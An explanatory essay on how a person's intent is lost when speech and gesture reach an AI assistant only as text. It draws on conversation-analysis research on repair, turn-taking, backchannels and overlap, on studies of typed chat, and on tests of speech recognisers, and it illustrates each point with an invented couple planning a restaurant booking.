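# What AI assistants lose about a person's intent when interaction is reduced to text

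## How intent reaches an assistant, and where it can be lost

People in conversation rarely put everything they want into words. They also use timing, tone of voice, gesture and frequent small corrections, and their listeners act on all of these. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually receives only text, either typed or transcribed by software from a recording, and has to infer from it what the person wants. Sociologists, software designers, machine-learning researchers and doctors have each studied parts of what is lost.

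In an invented example, Ana is in the kitchen with her husband, Ben, and wants him to change a restaurant booking. "Can you move dinner to Friday," she begins, and Ben raises his eyebrows. "No, Saturday," she says, and he says "mm-hm" before she has finished the word. "If they still have the big table." She pauses, glances at their small daughter on the floor, and adds, stressing the first word, "*early*, though." Ben nods and picks up his phone.

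If a phone on the counter had been transcribing Ana, an assistant would have received this:

> can you move dinner to friday no saturday if they still have the big table early though

The text contains every word Ana spoke, but not her pause, her stress on "early" or her glance at the child. It also leaves out Ben's raised eyebrows, which made her notice the mistake, and the "mm-hm" that let her move on. The glance is probably the most serious loss, because Ben could tell from it that dinner had to be early enough for the girl's eight o'clock bedtime. Ben also knew two things that no recording would have captured, because Ana never said them: which restaurant she meant, and that she would rather keep the old booking than end up with none.

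### Intent, and some terms for talk

Intent is what a person wants from an exchange, and it has three layers: the request itself, the purpose behind it, and the limits the person takes for granted. Ana requests a new time for the booking. Her purpose is to have a family dinner that a small child can sit through. Her limits include keeping the same restaurant and not cancelling the old table until the new one is certain.

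AI companies make similar distinctions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, separates a user's immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata". Someone who asks for a bug fix wants the bug gone, presumably wants the whole program to work, and expects the code to stay in the same programming language, though they might never think to say so. Even the immediate request takes some judgement to interpret, since a person who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) gives a practical reason for looking beyond the instruction: the company's models now take more consequential actions, in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address.

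A turn is one person's stretch of talk, or one message in a chat. Grounding is how people establish that they have understood something well enough for the purpose at hand. Ana and Ben needed about a second of grounding to settle on Saturday. Ben's "mm-hm" was a backchannel, a short signal, such as a nod, that a listener gives without taking over the turn. Ben said it while Ana was still speaking, so it was also an example of overlap, which is two people speaking at the same time. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, tempo and pauses of speech, and it put the emphasis on "early".

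### What recordings show

Conversation analysis is the study of how talk is organised. The sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson founded it. Analysts record conversations that would have happened anyway, play them back many times, and transcribe them in detail using notation that Jefferson devised. They write down the words, the length of each silence, the exact point where one voice overlaps another, and the sounds that speakers stretch or cut off. Then they look at what each person does next. A reply shows how its speaker understood the previous turn, so analysts have evidence of what an utterance meant to the people present and don't have to guess what anyone was thinking.

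An exchange between a patient and a physician, recorded by the researcher Richard Frankel and reproduced in the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), shows why transcripts include silences. The patient says of her chemotherapy that "it won't have any lasting effects on havin' kids will it?" The physician says nothing for 2.2 seconds. The patient then asks, "It will?" and he says he is afraid so. Without the silence, she would seem to reverse herself for no reason. Suchman treats the silence as the physician's turn, which lets him avoid giving bad news by openly disagreeing with her.

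Suchman first spent about twenty hours in offices watching newcomers use the copier. She could see that they were confused, but she was just as confused as they were. Interviews would not have helped much either, since people's accounts of what they did leave out the fleeting circumstances that guided them. She then turned to video, which let her and her colleagues return to the same moment and check an interpretation against it. Such close work covers few cases, so it is better at showing how something happens than how often.

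### Three routes to text

Intent reaches most assistants by one of three routes.

A person may type a request directly, as Ana might with "move dinner to Saturday, early, big table if possible". Because she puts the request into text herself, she can reread it and delete "Friday" before anyone sees it, but she also has to guess what the reader will need. Suchman reports a comparison by the researcher Burke of instructors who explained how to assemble a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on audio tape and in writing. Whether the instruction was interactive mattered more than whether it was spoken or written. Instructors who could get no response over-explained, apparently to prevent every possible problem, while those who were face to face with the learner began with a minimal description and watched to see if it was enough. So typing itself does less damage than one might expect,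 as long as the recipient can respond. Speech still had an advantage in a related analysis by Cohen, where experts on the telephone checked more often than experts at a keyboard that the learner had found the right part.

On the second route, a person speaks and speech-recognition software transcribes the words. This spares the person the effort of composing and keeps most of the words, including false starts unless the software removes them. An ordinary transcript records little or none of the person's prosody, timing, facial expressions, or gestures. The software may also get a word wrong, and the wrong word will look as certain as the rest of the text.

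In the remaining route, software transcribes the talk, a language model summarises the transcript, and a person or another program works from the summary. Clinical scribes, which record a consultation and draft the medical note, work this way, as do many meeting tools. A summary of Ana's request might read "User wants dinner reservation moved to Saturday." This is accurate but omits the big table and the word "early", and someone who has only the summary can't tell that anything is missing.

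Whichever route it took, the text then goes into a language model. The software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model has many layers of arithmetic, and each layer changes a token's numbers according to the tokens before it, so "early" after "dinner" ends up different from "early" after "retired". The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers train the model to predict enormous amounts of existing text, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies. Without that further training, it might just continue a request instead of answering it. Apart from what it learned in training, the model's only information about Ana is in the text: her message, earlier messages, the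 operator's instructions, and any files or stored notes the software adds. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, but they reason from the same text. The main exception is a speech model that takes in sound directly instead of relying on a transcript.

### Four kinds of loss

Intent can go missing at four points between the person and the assistant's output.

- It is never expressed. Ana does not mention the bedtime, so neither a recording nor a transcript contains it.
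- She expresses it, and the conversion to text drops it. Her stress on "early" is in the sound and absent from the transcript, and a summary may drop the word as well.
- It is present in the text, and the assistant misreads it. "Early though" reaches the assistant, which takes it to mean early in the day and books a lunch.
- The assistant understands it and leaves it out of the output. Its working notes include the big table, and its message to the restaurant does not.

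An evaluator has to look for each of these losses in a different place. Comparing the recording with the text shows what the conversion dropped. Comparing the text with the output shows that something went wrong after that, but often not whether the assistant misread a detail or understood it and left it out. Telling those two apart requires the working notes or a follow-up question. None of these records contains what the person never expressed, and only the person can supply it.

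People can't always tell whether they have been understood, though. Suchman recounts an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room. The counsellor answered at random. The students still found coherent advice in the answers, and when two answers conflicted, they assumed the counsellor had changed his mind or had a deeper point. A user who feels understood by an assistant may likewise be reading some of that understanding into its replies.

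"Never expressed" also covers three situations that call for different treatment. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and sorted the details users leave unspecified by what each system's design assumes about them. The user may have left the detail open, as Ana has with the choice between two equally early tables, and then a sensible default is enough. The user may have a definite answer but not have conveyed it, like the bedtime, and then a direct question will bring it out. Or the user may have no answer yet, but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them. If the big table has gone, for example, Ana may not know whether she would take two small ones on the terrace until she is offered them, and a general question about what she would like instead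 may get only "I don't know". The review covers what designers assume, not what users have in mind, so it doesn't show how common each situation is.

### Two views of intent

Saying that intent is lost assumes that it was complete to begin with. On one view, a person forms a complete intent and puts it into words using conventions the listener shares, and the listener recovers it. Suchman calls this view the planning model, and found it built into the photocopier she studied. Her colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had given the machine an "expert help system". The user answered questions about her originals and the copies she wanted, and the system turned her answers into a job specification, which it used to select a plan. It then displayed the plan's instructions one screen at a time, moving on when it detected the effect of an action, such as closing a cover. It could not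 detect how she had understood the instructions. If she misunderstood a step that the machine did not register and then closed the cover, the next screen appeared, and she took this as confirmation that she had done everything right so far.

Suchman's view, a common one in conversation analysis, is that people partly work out what they want as they act and talk. She treats a plan as a resource that people consult beforehand and use afterwards to explain themselves, but that does not determine what they do in between. Often they do not know in any detail what they are aiming for until they come across something they like, which they then identify as what they were after "all along". She makes a similar argument about what speakers take for granted, using an exercise in which Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, everything the speakers had understood by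 it. The more precision he demanded, the longer the task grew, and the students gave up. In Suchman's account, they had no finished list to copy out because each clarification produced more to clarify.

If she is right, text can keep intent from forming, which is worse than losing it. Ana said Saturday because Ben raised his eyebrows. A chat assistant gives no such sign while she types, and by the time it answers, the booking may already be set for Friday.

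The photocopier is weak evidence about today's assistants in one respect, because it could only match users to a handful of plans, and a language model has no such restriction. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of her book, Suchman bases her case on the very unequal access that user and machine have to their situation, an argument that has aged better. Her account also allows people to start with a goal. Her model of situated action is the Trukese navigator of the Pacific, who sets out without a charted course and steers by wind, waves and stars, but can point to his destination at any moment.

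Recent work on language models has taken up the same idea. *Conversations in Space* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which users struggle to state their goals precisely and refine them as they go. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who finds a draft essay wrong and asks for "a unique tone". When the assistant asks what kind, the user does not know, and learns only from seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. The paper models the user's intent as a set of wants that can grow with each turn, I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T. At turn t the user can voice only the wants already in Iₜ. A new want enters the set when it refines one the user already has and the assistant's reply either shows it or asks about it specifically.

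They tested models on simulated users who behaved this way. A small Llama model instructed to help users discover what they wanted mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. A Qwen model with the same instructions offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The simulation was built on the assumption that people behave this way, so these figures apply only if they do. A trial with 75 people on writing tasks is better evidence. Those who worked with a model trained to help users discover what they wanted were more satisfied and finished sooner.

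Both views are probably right, but about different wants. Ana needed to be home by eight before she said anything, while the essay writer had no particular tone in mind until there were drafts to react to. The practical difficulty is that the two kinds of want can look identical in a message.

On the transmission view, a system loses intent when it fails to capture what a person wants. Builders would therefore work on better transcripts, models that take in sound, more context about the user, and questions about what is missing. Testing would also be fairly simple, because testers could ask people to write down what they want beforehand and count how much of it the output reflects.

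A builder who takes Suchman's view will put effort into the exchange itself, with short early drafts, options that differ substantially, and corrections that are easy to make. Evaluation has to follow the whole conversation, because there is no correct answer at the start to score against. The system should also track which wishes are still tentative. Ram and colleagues found that almost none of the systems they reviewed do this. The builder also takes on a new risk, because the options offered shape what the person comes to want. Ram and colleagues warn that after enough rounds of suggestion and acceptance, users may come to believe that the system's idea was their own.

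## How people repair misunderstanding in conversation

When Ana changed "Friday" to "Saturday", she was doing what conversation analysts call repair, which means dealing with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Repair covers more than mistakes. It includes searching for a forgotten name, or starting to say "the bell rang" and beginning again with "the doorbell rang", even though "bell" wasn't wrong. People also let obvious errors pass without comment. The standard account, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, draws on a large collection of recorded conversations, most of them on audio tape.

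### Who starts a repair, and who finishes it

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks separated the person who starts a repair, by signalling that something is wrong, from the person who completes it, by supplying the fix. Speaker and listener can each do either, as in these invented cases:

| | The speaker supplies the fix | The listener supplies the fix |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker signals trouble** | Ana says "a table for four, no, five". | Ana can't remember the head waiter's name, and Ben says "Marco". |
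| **The listener signals trouble** | Ana says "ask for Marco", Ben says "Who?", and she explains that Marco is the head waiter. | Ana says "ask for Mario", and Ben says "You mean Marco?" |

Ana's "Four, no, five" is self-repair. Ben's "Who?" prompts Ana to clarify what she said, which is other-initiated repair. Ana fixes her own words in both cases, and in the recordings this was far more common than a listener correcting the speaker.

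Ana's switch from Friday to Saturday is harder to classify. On audio alone, it would sound like self-repair, but the video shows Ben raising his eyebrows first, so he seems to have initiated the repair.

Speakers and listeners have chances to start a repair in a fixed order. The speaker can start one while still talking, or in the moment after the turn could have ended. The listener can then start one in the next turn. If the listener replies without signalling trouble, the speaker has another chance after the reply. Nearly all the repairs that Schegloff and colleagues found began in these three turns.

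Many misunderstandings come to light at that last chance. Suppose Ana asks, "Is Saturday all right?" and Ben says, "Yes, they had a table." His answer shows her that he thought she was asking about the restaurant, so she says, "No, I meant for you." Her correction is called third-position repair. In one of the 1977 recordings, a woman asks which ones are open and which are closed, and the man she is talking to starts pointing them out. She tells him that she means the roads, not the shelters.

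A speaker may also use the third turn to fix a slip that the listener never reacted to. In another recording, Hannah says that someone is going to make "his own paintings", Bea says "Mm hm", and Hannah then changes "paintings" to "frames". Schegloff's later *Third turn repair* (1997) distinguishes this kind of correction from third-position repair, which it describes as the most common kind of repair to begin this late. The difference matters when reading chat logs for signs of failure, because Ana's "No, I meant for you" is evidence that Ben's reply was wrong, but Hannah's correction is not evidence against Bea's.

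### Why speakers mostly correct themselves

The "preference" for self-correction is a technical term for how conversation is organized, not for what anyone wants. Speakers get the first two chances to correct a problem and usually succeed within the same turn. Listeners rarely interrupt to start a repair. They tend to wait until the turn ends, and often a little longer, which gives the speaker extra time to notice the problem. When listeners do step in, they mostly point out the problem and let the speaker fix it.

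Listeners leave the correction to the speaker even when they plainly know the answer. In one transcript, three children are playing tag in the water, and Steven, who is "it", counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan waits until he reaches ten, then asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeats the same wrong sequence. He says "seven" only after Nancy asks "Eleven?", and neither girl gives him the number.

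Schegloff and colleagues explain this by arguing that a listener who understands a turn well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to answer it, and normally just answers. So when listeners do correct a speaker, they tend to phrase the correction as a guess ("You mean Marco?") or a joke, and a flat correction can come across as disagreement. From limited data, they suggest that children are an exception, since adults seem to correct them more freely, and that the same may hold for anyone still learning.

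Transcription can also easily obscure self-repair within a turn. Speakers usually signal it with a cut-off word, a stretched sound or an "uh". One speaker in the 1977 data says that people "won't feel obligated tuh sell", stops, and adds "tuh buy". On the tape, "buy" replaces "sell", but a plain transcript would read "obligated to sell to buy", as if people had to sell in order to buy. In a medical note, the same loss could leave in a treatment that the speaker had retracted.

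### Three ways to signal trouble

The 1977 paper used English conversations and gave no counts. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues counted cases of other-initiated repair in 12 languages from 8 language families, including English, Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They filmed families and friends talking, often while eating, cooking or playing games. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Leaving aside repeated attempts at the same problem, 95% of cases began within about four minutes of the one before.

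Listeners in every language used the same three types of signal:

- With an open request, such as "Huh?", the listener signals a problem without locating it. The speaker typically repeats the whole turn.
- With a restricted request, such as "Who?", the listener asks about one part, and the speaker repeats or clarifies that part.
- With a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", the listener proposes an understanding, and the speaker typically just confirms it.

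Open requests such as "huh?", restricted requests and restricted offers accounted for an average of 92% of cases in a language, and most of the rest combined these types. The more specific the signal, the longer it is, from a mean of 3.7 characters for open requests to 10.4 for restricted requests and 13.0 for restricted offers. The speaker's answer, meanwhile, gets shorter relative to the original turn. A listener who wanted to save their own effort would therefore say "huh?" every time and leave the work to the speaker.

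Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that listeners choose the most specific signal they can, as Schegloff and colleagues had proposed for English. Their evidence is that the choice shifts with conditions. When nothing in particular interfered, their statistical model estimated a 39% chance that a signal would be an open request. The chance rose to 78% with noise during the troublesome turn, and to 76% with overlap or when the listener was busy with something else. If the first signal was an open request and did not solve the problem, the chance that the next would also be open was only about 17%.

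These figures are shares of the signals people gave, so they don't show how much more often people misunderstood each other in a noisy room. A direct test of "the most specific they can" would also need a measure of how much each listener had caught, which nobody took. But the pattern is what one would expect if people say "huh?" mainly when they have caught too little to ask a more specific question. It also means that the speaker can learn from the type of signal, as when Ben asks "Who?" and Ana can tell that he heard the rest.

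The researchers compared the length of the turn that caused the trouble with the combined length of the signal and the fix. Although the repair took two turns, the original turn was slightly longer, at an estimated 1.2 times the length of the whole repair (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.47). This held across the languages and for all three types of signal. When the researchers instead paired repairs with randomly chosen troublesome turns, the repairs were 1.7 times as long as the turns. Repairs can be short because speakers don't repeat what was already understood. In the 1977 data, for example, one speaker asks "Who?" and another answers "Sibbie's sister", without repeating that she had a baby.

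### Trouble that nobody repairs

A count of repairs leaves out every misunderstanding that no one signaled. *We're running out of fuel*, a paper on why people fail to repair misunderstandings, takes its title from a radio message sent in January 1990. After an hour of circling near New York's JFK airport, the first officer of Avianca Flight 52 said those words to the controller, who replied, "Okay." The crew had not used the standard words for an emergency, and the controller did not treat it as one. When the captain asked whether the controller knew, the first officer said he had already told him. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island.

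Neither man knew of the misunderstanding, so neither repaired it. According to the paper, people may also let a misunderstanding stand because it does not matter much or because fixing it would be more trouble than it is worth. In the paper's example, adapted from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a café customer orders English breakfast tea. The server asks, "That was Earl Grey?" and the customer says "Right." He may not have cared which tea he got, or he may have wanted to avoid the small awkwardness of correcting the server. Either way, the server asked a good, specific question and received a false confirmation.

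Conversation analysts often take the absence of repair as a sign that people understood each other well enough to go on. This inference is reasonable for Ana and Ben, who can see each other and will find out by Saturday if they misunderstood, but it is riskier for a system that treats every uncorrected reply as a success.

### Repair in typed chat

When people type, they do much of this repair where the other person can't see it. For the thesis *Chatting Online* (2014), Joanne Meredith collected one-to-one Facebook chats between friends, along with recordings of participants' screens that show what they typed and deleted before sending. In *Repair* (2014), a paper drawn from this research, Meredith and Stokoe distinguish visible repair, which both people can see, from "message construction repair", which only the writer can see.

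Much of the hidden repair, which people made before sending a message, changed the message's purpose. Isla, who was discussing with her friend Guy who would get which room in a shared house, began to write that she and Becca would have to take the small room for half a year each. Before sending, she changed "becca and I" to "two of us", so Guy never saw that she had been about to volunteer. In another chat she started what looks like a goodbye ("speak t"), replaced it with "let me know when", and finally sent "you training tuesday?", which is all that appears in the log. Visible repairs mostly corrected typing errors.

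People often edit typed messages before sending them, and recipients don't see those edits. In *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination* (2023), Mills and Redeker had pairs of Dutch-speaking students guide each other through mazes by typed chat. They estimate that students deleted text before sending 39% of messages in the first half of the session and 34% in the second.

Mills and Redeker also tested what happens when the partner sees those deletions. For 33 of the 57 pairs, the chat software sometimps restored the deleted words and added an "umm". If a player typed "top square" and changed it to "top row", the partner saw "top square umm I meant row". These pairs moved towards more systematic descriptions, such as "row 3 column 4", which usually go with better performance. Yet they solved fewer mazes than the other 24 pairs and needed more messages. Mills and Redeker suggest that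 some restored deletions showed partners where the writer was having trouble counting rows. Others were only typing errors, which made messages harder to read and may have made the writer seem less competent. The experiment can't separate these effects, but it does give a reason not to simply pass drafts to the recipient, since they contain words the writer had decided not to send.

Because a message arrives whole, visible repair also happens in different places. In an earlier study of chat rooms that Meredith summarises, Schönfeldt and Golato argued that chat has no room for repair immediately after a turn or in the third turn. Meredith agrees about repair immediately after a turn. A writer who spots a slip after sending has to send another message, as Isla did when she posted half a smiley and then the missing "S". But Meredith found repairs in the third turn, because the other person sometimes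 replied before the correction arrived. Callum congratulated someone on "a ew pb" (a personal best), and Isla answered "wait wait wait" before his correction, "new", appeared. He didn't say what it corrected, so Isla had to match it to a message further up the screen.

Messages also cross. While Isla was typing that she needed to cook, her friend Joe wrote that someone had tried to add photos of him. Her message appeared one second after his, so they had two topics running at once. They coped without difficulty, and Meredith found that such crossing rarely caused misunderstanding. It did in one case, when Joe wrote that "it" might be private. He could have meant an invitation he had just mentioned or a separate chat he was having with Isla's flatmate. Isla asked "what's private" and two seconds later wrote "oh right", having worked it out herself.

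*Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 two-person chats from a public support channel for Ubuntu, a free operating system. One person needed help with a problem, the other offered it, and they usually had to establish from scratch what each of them knew. Three computer science students marked every stretch of "friction", a disruption that arose because the two people had different ideas of what they had already established.

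In one chat, a helper suggested a command and put the word "try" in front of it. The other person typed "try" as part of the command, and an error message revealed the mistake seven turns later. Speaking aloud, the helper might have paused between "try" and the command. In another chat, the helper recommended a program called nmap. The person asking for help wrote, "how about nmap?" The helper took this as a suggestion and replied, "yeah, i said nmap". The person then clarified the question with a third-position repair, "I mean how do I use nmap to find that out?"

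The students found friction in 61% of the chats, including 53% of those that solved the problem and 64% of those that made no progress. Sarkar and colleagues also looked more closely at explicit requests for repair in 70 of the chats. The other person never addressed 31% of these requests in chats that made no progress, compared with 23% in chats that made at least some progress.

The paper reports a significant link between friction and success, but the evidence for it is weak. Friction occurred in 32 of the 60 solved chats and 90 of the 140 others, and a simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.15. The counts of unanswered requests are also small (11 out of 36 and 17 out of 75). Hard problems could cause both friction and failure. The sample was deliberately weighted towards long chats, which have more room for friction, so 61% is not the rate for support chats in general. The students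 also often disagreed about where friction occurred. The study is more convincing on how misunderstandings arise in text and how long they can last before anyone notices.

### What a text interface removes, keeps and adds

In a text interface, the listener cannot react while the other person is still composing a message. The pause after the message is no longer a useful signal either, because the other person may only be typing or have left the room. An assistant usually leaves no pause, because it starts work as soon as the message arrives.

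A builder can restore some of that time. The assistant can start with steps that are easy to undo, and the interface can accept further messages while the assistant works. The assistant should also treat a short message that follows a longer one as a possible correction, even if it isn't marked as one. In a study by Collister that Meredith cites, World of Warcraft players marked their corrections with an asterisk, as in "out*" after "ot", but Meredith's friends often sent only the corrected word.

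Text still lets the listener respond and the speaker reply, "No, I meant". Assistants don't always use these opportunities well, but the medium doesn't prevent them from doing so. The findings on specificity suggest that an assistant's question should show which part it didn't understand. "Could you clarify?", like "huh?", makes the user restate everything without learning which part failed. "Which restaurant?" shows that the assistant understood the rest, and "The Italian place on Saturday at six?" needs only a yes. But a user can accept a wrong guess as easily as a right one, as the café example shows. When a mistake would be serious, it is safer to ask the user to name the restaurant.

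Text gives people time to compose a message before they send it and keeps it visible afterwards. Ditchfield lists both among the distinguishing features of typed chat in *Spinning interactional plates* (2023). An assistant therefore receives a tidier request than Ben did, with fewer false starts, but without the hesitation that might have shown that Ana was unsure about the day. Ana can scroll up to check whether she wrote "Friday".

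Many assistants also let users edit a sent message and rerun the conversation from that point, a form of repair that speech does not have. Users don't have to explain what went wrong, and the misunderstanding stays out of the text the model processes next. But the final conversation then contains no correction such as "No, I meant", so developers looking for these failures need the earlier versions too. Editing a message also doesn't undo actions the assistant has already taken, such as emailing a restaurant.

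## What timing, overlap and short sounds convey, and what transcripts drop

When Ana chose Saturday, Ben said "mm-hm" before she finished the word, and she carried on. If he had waited a full second, she might have asked whether Saturday was a problem. Most transcripts would look the same in both cases, if they kept the "mm-hm" at all.

### How listeners know when to speak

Research on this mostly starts from Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. In their recordings one person nearly always spoke at a time, although nobody had fixed in advance who would speak next or for how long. They explained this with a few rules. Speakers build turns out of sentences, clauses, phrases and single words, and listeners can usually tell from the start of such a unit roughly what it will take to finish it. If Ana says "Could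 you call the", Ben knows that at least a noun is still to come. A point where the unit could be complete is a "transition-relevance place", and there the rules apply in order:

1. If the speaker has chosen who speaks next, for instance by asking that person a question, that person should start.
2. Otherwise anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody does, the speaker may continue, and the rules apply again at the next such point.

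To take turns smoothly, listeners have to predict when a turn will end. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports that people need more than 600 milliseconds to plan even one word, but the usual gap between turns is about 200. Even with replies prepared, waiting for silence would usually be too slow. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain short silences, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise that the speaker has stopped. Choosing between even two prepared replies takes about 350 more. Yet in the conversations reviewed, 70% to 82% of changes of speaker came within 500 milliseconds. In one experiment, people listened to recorded turns and pressed a button when they expected each to end. When the wording was predictable, their brain activity showed that they began getting ready about halfway through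 the turn.

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) published the best-known figures for the gap between a question and its answer in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*. They timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, and the averages for individual languages ranged from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. They counted a nod or an audible breath as the start of an answer, so a system that detected only words would measure longer gaps.

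Other samples give different averages. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 milliseconds across 62 questions and answers in the Australian language Garrwa. A fifth of a second fairly describes what many people are used to, but it is a poor fixed setting for a product meant to work in every language.

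### What a late answer suggests

Because the usual gap is so short, people notice a longer one. Levinson and Torreira quote a telephone caller who asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, "by any chance". Two seconds pass, and the caller answers his own question with "Probably not."

Conversation analysts call a refusal, a disagreement or any other answer that goes against the request "dispreferred". Like the "preference" for self-correction, the term doesn't describe what anyone wants. Dispreferred answers tend to come late. In the research that Levinson and Torreira review, a plain yes became less likely once the gap passed 300 milliseconds, and gaps of 700 milliseconds or more were associated with dispreferred answers. In experiments, listeners began to suspect an unwelcome answer at about 600 milliseconds. In the ten-language study, too, people confirmed something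 faster than they denied it, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*.

The delay is useful because it comes before the refusal. Ana can soften her request during the silence, so Ben never has to say no. But the delay is only a hint, because people also take longer to answer "who" and "where" questions than yes-or-no questions, and longer when their answer needs more words.

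### Why most overlap is not interruption

Predicting the end of a turn also produces a lot of overlap. Sacks and colleagues describe several ways people can follow the turn-taking rules and still talk at once. Two listeners may start together, since the first to start gets the turn. A speaker may stretch the last word, or add something after the turn could have ended. In one recording, somebody asks "What's yer name again please sir", and the other man starts giving his name over the last words. Jefferson wrote a paper on this kind of overlap. Listeners also sometimes predict wrongly. In an example Levinson and Torreira cite, the listener takes "biscuits" for the end of the turn, but the speaker goes on to say "and cheese".

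Overlap becomes a contest only when both people keep going. Levinson and Torreira, drawing on Schegloff's later work, describe how both speakers then slow down, get louder and repeat syllables until one drops out.

They also measured overlap in 348 English telephone conversations lasting about 38 hours in total. Both people spoke at once for only 3.8% of the time. Speech overlapped at 30% of the changes of speaker, for a median of about a fifth of a second. Of 200 overlaps they examined more closely, 73% involved a backchannel or a brief agreement such as "yeah". In 37%, the first speaker had just reached a point where their turn could have ended, and 29% followed a silence, when both people tended to start together. One overlap could belong to several of these groups. Repeated syllables or words, a possible sign that the two were competing to speak, appeared in 8%.

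So a system that treats every overlap as an interruption will usually be wrong.

### What happens between the recording and the text

Suppose Ana and Ben are still planning their Saturday. A conversation analyst might transcribe part of it like this:

```
1  Ana:  We could eat at fi- at six, [and then you'd drive home?
2  Ben:                              [Mm hm
3        (0.9)
4  Ben:  .hh Su:re.
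```

In Jefferson's notation, the hyphen marks a word cut short and the square brackets show where the voices begin to overlap. The number is a silence in seconds, ".hh" is an audible breath in, and the colon marks a stretched sound. An ordinary transcript of the same four lines might read:

> We could eat at six, and then you'd drive home? Sure.

The plain version gives an assistant no reason to doubt that Ben is happy with the whole plan. The detailed version shows that he responded differently to its two parts. He says "mm hm" straight after "six", so he probably accepts the time, but he is silent after the driving is mentioned. He may not want to drive, perhaps because he was hoping to have a glass of wine, so Ana should check before she counts on him.

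A typical system loses these details in several steps, though the order varies. It first finds the stretches of audio that contain speech and cuts the recording into segments, often at silences. Ana keeps talking after "six", so Ben's "mm hm" falls inside her segment.

The system then turns each segment into words. If it can transcribe only one voice at a time, it will probably drop the shorter, quieter one. It also has to work out who said what, which is called diarisation. When one microphone has recorded both people, the software can tell them apart only by the sound of their voices, and it may put the "mm hm" in Ana's sentence. A separate microphone for each person makes diarisation much easier.

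Next, clean-up software removes fillers, repeated words and false starts, and adds punctuation. It deletes Ana's "fi-", and with it the sign that she first had another time in mind.

Finally, the program that passes the text to a language model usually leaves out the time stamps. This loss is the easiest to avoid, because many speech recognisers already give a start and end time for each word. A developer can calculate the 0.9-second silence from those times and write it into the text as "[pause 0.9 s]", though the language model may still misjudge what the pause means.

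Some of these losses make a system score better. Word error rate, the usual measure of a speech recogniser, is the number of words it replaces, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *The timing bottleneck* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) points out that developers can lower this rate by excluding interjections, and can improve scores for diarisation (identifying who spoke when) by excluding all overlapping speech.

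### Two tests from 2023

Liesenfeld and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and Rev AI, along with the open-source Whisper. They used about an hour of informal conversation in each of six languages: English, Spanish, Dutch, French, Korean and Mandarin. Word error rates were around 50%, compared with the 5% that people often quote for human transcribers.

None of the transcription systems recorded any overlap, which in the human transcripts ranged from 10.5% of the conversation in Spanish to 20.8% in Korean. On average, the systems transcribed 304 of the 395 minutes of speech, and they often merged separate turns. English turns averaged 2.8 seconds in the human transcripts and 6.6 seconds in the systems' transcripts.

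In all six languages, the systems tended to lose interjections such as "mmhm" and "huh?", small grammatical words, and the short words people use to open a turn. Many of these occur where voices overlap, and interjections and turn openers are also rare in the formal, one-person speech that developers mostly use for training. Losing "huh?" is particularly awkward because the transcript then omits a request for repair.

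To test how this affected the interpretation of intent, Liesenfeld and colleagues used a simple program to label utterances as questions, statements, backchannels and so on, both in the human transcripts of the English conversations and in the output of four of the recognisers. For the eight most common labels, the counts differed from those for the human transcripts by an average of 27.8% with NVIDIA's system and 47.4% with Rev AI's. In the recognisers' output, the program found too few backchannels and agreements, and generally too many questions.

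An eight-second excerpt shows how such errors arise. One speaker says "pardon?", but two of the transcripts merge the word into the other speaker's turn, so the request for repair is lost. Whisper split off the fragment "in your house", and the labelling program marked it as a yes-or-no question. The researchers deliberately chose a crude program as a demonstration. A current language model that reads the whole conversation would be less likely to mislabel "in your house", but it would have more trouble with "pardon?", because nothing in those transcripts would show that the other person had said it.

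*Mm-hm, Uh-uh* (Tran, Latif and colleagues, 2023) examines short sounds such as "mm-hm", "uh" and "oh". Two graduate students read transcripts of 36 primary-care visits aloud in a studio. In November 2021 the team ran the recordings through Google's and Amazon's speech recognisers for clinical conversation. The short sounds made up 3,284 (2.4%) of the 135,647 words in the visits. Only 76 of them, or 0.06% of all words, carried clinical information, nearly always as a patient's yes or no answer.

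| Error rate | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Common short sounds | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Short sounds carrying clinical information | 94.7% | 98.7% |

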